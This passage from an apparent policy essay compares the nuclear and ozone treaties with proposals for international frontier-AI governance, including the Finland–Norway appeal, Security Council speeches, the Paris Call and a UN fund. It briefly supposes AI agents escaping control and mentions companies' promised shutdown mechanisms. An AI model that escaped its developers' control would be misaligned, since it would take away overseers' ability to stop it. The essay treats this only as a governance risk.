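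Developing countries have complained that the treaty sets no sum for sharing technology. They have also complained that the agency's fund for technical cooperation relies on voluntary contributions, which brought in roughly €90 million a year in the early 2020s for projects across more than 100 countries.

Their second complaint is that suppliers changed the terms afterwards. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set rules on sales that most members of the treaty had no part in writing. In 2008 the group let its members sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which had never signed the treaty and had kept its weapons. Access to that technology was one of the rewards other countries had received for giving up the bomb.

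The third complaint is about disarmament. The treaty's 2015 and 2022 review conferences ended without an agreed text, and anger at the five nuclear powers led to the separate nuclear ban treaty of 2017.

An AI treaty could avoid the first complaint by stating an amount and a date. The second is harder to avoid, because the companies and governments that control advanced chips can always jointly tighten their terms. The San Francisco Declaration already brings several of them together.

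### The ozone treaty's grace period and fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten extra years to comply. That was not enough for China and India, which were about to make many more refrigerators and saw no reason to pay more for new chemicals because richer countries had damaged the ozone layer.

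In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up a fund, to which richer countries must contribute. It pays only the extra cost of obeying the treaty's rules. If a new refrigerator factory costs $20 million with CFCs and $22 million without them, the fund pays $2 million. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion.

Three other features mattered to weak states. The committee that runs the fund has seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones, and when it votes, a decision needs a majority of each group. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined, which made staying outside costly. The fund also pays for small "ozone units" in more than 140 governments, so each has staff whose job is to carry out the treaty.

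The national ozone units set up under the Montreal Protocol are the closest precedent for the specialists that an AI treaty might place in an overworked ministry. Afghanistan joined the protocol in 2004 and Iraq in 2008, both during wars, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations belonged. Developing countries stopped nearly all use of CFCs by 2010, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

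Conditions for the ozone treaty were unusually favourable. Chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell, so factory owners gave up little, whereas nobody has a substitute for AI that gives the same benefits without the danger. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Air measurements could not show that a company had trained a forbidden AI model.

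A ten-year delay in compliance would make no sense for a ban on using AI to design pathogens, because one exempt laboratory could cause a disaster. A delay would do little harm for rules that require local companies to test ordinary products, which are the rules poor countries find expensive. For rules on training frontier models, a delay would be harmless only until an exempt country became able to train one.

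### Who signed the Finland and Norway appeal

The leaders of Finland and Norway published their appeal two days before the Security Council met on frontier AI. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission backed it at its launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The table sorts the original 20 into the four groups.

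| Group | Signatories at launch |
|---|---|
| Insecure, no leading AI industry | Bahrain, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye |
| Calmer, no leading AI industry | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain |
| Threatened, with a leading AI industry | United Arab Emirates |
| Frontier states | None |

Several placements in the first and third groups are debatable. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are rich, but they lie on the Gulf, where war between the United States and Iran has disrupted shipping. The Emirates have a national AI company and train their own models, though not at the level of OpenAI's or Google's. South Africa and Türkiye have serious economic troubles, but much stronger institutions than Somalia. None of the 20 is on the World Bank's list of conflict-affected and fragile states,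 and the 20 don't include Israel or South Korea.

The signatories want companies to test frontier models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge them. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and to give countries in every region access to research capacity, expertise and reliable model testing (President of the Republic of Finland). They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

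The agreement covers more of what insecure states need than the channel between the United States and China does. Expertise would help a ministry without specialists, and a meeting called when a model crossed a threshold would give these states warning and some say. But the signatories committed no money to providing the expertise they promised, and the future institution would learn that a model had crossed a threshold only if the model's developer or that developer's government reported it. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign at the launch.

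### Other proposals, by the same test

Four of the invited speakers at the Security Council meeting made proposals, which Xinhua summarised. The table compares these proposals with other current initiatives. A dash means the proposal, as its authors or reporters described it, contains nothing of that kind.

| Proposal | Staff or cheap duties | Access | Warning, aid or a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | – | – | Warning for two governments |
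| Finland and Norway appeal | Expertise and evaluation, no budget | Promise not to widen the gap | A body that could convene states |
| Yoshua Bengio | One definition of an AI incident | – | Shared incident reports |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | – | – | Secure channels to governments and operators of critical infrastructure |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow bans that all states could support | – | Notice of incidents that affect global security |
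| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | – | More use of open-source tools | Publication of what AI agents did |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | – | Aim of wide availability | Incident reporting as a priority |
| UN capacity-building fund | Training | Skills and computing power | – |

Amodei's example of a narrow ban was a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons. Any government could easily accept this, but it would add little on its own because the Biological Weapons Convention has banned developing such weapons by any means since 1975. That treaty has no inspectors and a tiny support staff. A useful agreement would require developers to block requests for help with biological weapons and let others check that they had done so, which is why Amodei also asked for ways to evaluate models and verify commitments.

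Verification suits a treaty with unequal duties because it would fall almost entirely on the countries where developers train models. There would be nothing to inspect in Somalia. Incident reporting is different, because a ministry can't report an intrusion it doesn't notice. Delangue's proposal to make companies share full records of their agents' actions would help countries with analysts able to read them. For other countries, an alert identifying the danger and how to fix it would help more.

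The Paris Call, which France published on 9 November 2026, builds on the Finland and Norway appeal. Policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it and promised ways of shutting systems down (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA objected that it had no means of enforcement. For an insecure state, the companies' signatures are more valuable than another government's, since the companies are the first to know when an agent escapes, but the Call is a declaration that nobody can enforce.

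Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the capacity-building fund in February 2026, and DR Congo's prime minister supported the fund in September. An equal split among 134 developing countries would give each about $22 million, enough to pay ten specialists $100,000 a year for more than 20 years. That sum would buy very little computing power by frontier standards, and the whole fund is about a thousandth of what closing the gap in internet access would cost. The fund would therefore help governments that lack staff far more than those that want to catch up in AI.

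Governments also have reason to doubt that the money will come. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide and raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries' climate plans by 2020, but did not reach that amount until 2022.

Nobody in the table offers help after an AI disaster, such as engineers to restart a power grid or emergency loans to a country that has lost 5% of its output. This is surprising, because such aid is useful to an insecure state, spreads no dangerous technology, and costs nothing until a disaster happens.

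### Whether side payments would dilute safety

A negotiator who cares mainly about loss of control could object that every concession has a drawback. Money spent on data centres cannot be spent on testing models. Bargaining over access takes time that negotiators may not have. More members can also mean weaker rules. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges that including everyone makes the UN process legitimate but agreement harder. The summit texts seem to confirm this, since the New Delhi declaration put access first and left safety out.

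The New Delhi text supports the objection less than it seems to, because governments there promised very little access and so did not trade safety for it.

Offering access is a more serious problem when the technology itself is dangerous. India's 1974 nuclear test depended on a reactor that Canada had given for peaceful use. A treaty that supplied frontier models to every member could arm the groups it was meant to stop, especially where officials are easy to bribe or an armed movement might capture the ministry that holds them. Inspections would not solve this, because a thief can copy a model in hours and no one can take the copy back.

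The ozone fund suggests a limit on what a treaty should pay for. Its members paid the cost of keeping the rules, so the money also reduced the danger. An AI treaty could do the same by paying for incident teams, laboratories that detect new diseases, backup controls for power stations, and tests in local languages. These also protect people from near-term harm, which gives a cabinet facing a crisis a reason to approve them. Computing power for farming or health advice would be a separate promise, and suppliers could keep the models used for it well below the capability level that worries biologists.

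Unequal duties also reduce the supposed trade-off between broad membership and strict rules. The earlier calculation assumed that the same rules applied to everyone, so each new member could weaken them. If the United States and China accepted binding tests of their frontier models while Somalia only had to fill in a reporting form, Somalia would have little reason to ask for weaker tests. An AI treaty would put its strictest checks on the countries that have the dangerous technology, unlike the nuclear treaty, which put them on the countries without it. This would make the AI treaty easier for Somalia to accept than for the United States.

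The main political weakness of this approach is that the American government, which rejects international control over AI, would have to accept the heaviest duties and probably a large part of the bill. It might still fund some parts separately, since disease detection and cyber defence protect Americans too, and it has offered money to help countries adopt American AI. An insecure state that accepted all this help would gain staff and equipment but no vote on how frontier AI is governed.

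### The meetings in 2027

Three meetings in 2027 give governments a chance to make such offers. The second Global Dialogue is in New York in May. Its co-chairs' consultations on priorities feed into a September review of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that UN members adopted in 2024 (Center on International Cooperation). Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Jahangir and Hendrix report that the United Kingdom plans to put AI at the centre of its presidency of the G20 group of large economies and wants a single set of global principles and standards.

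The New York meeting is a good place to offer insecure states staff, early warning and a vote, because every government can attend. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue named the protection of children from AI as a recurring theme, and a minister in an insecure state can support that without diverting scarce political attention. The next co-chairs could pair incident reporting with child protection, so that one national contact handled both. Geneva is the better place to ask companies for commitments on access and early warning. Earlier summits have brought company heads and ministers together, and a few firms could promise more there than most governments could.

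The G20's members have the money, but almost none of them are insecure states. DR Congo and Somalia would have to speak through the African Union, which is a member. South Africa is a member in its own right and signed the Finland and Norway appeal, so it is the government most likely to ask that any common standards come with a budget.

A ministry with one AI specialist cannot prepare for all of this between May and September. Paying for a second specialist, and for both to travel, would be the cheapest offer anyone could make before the New York meeting.
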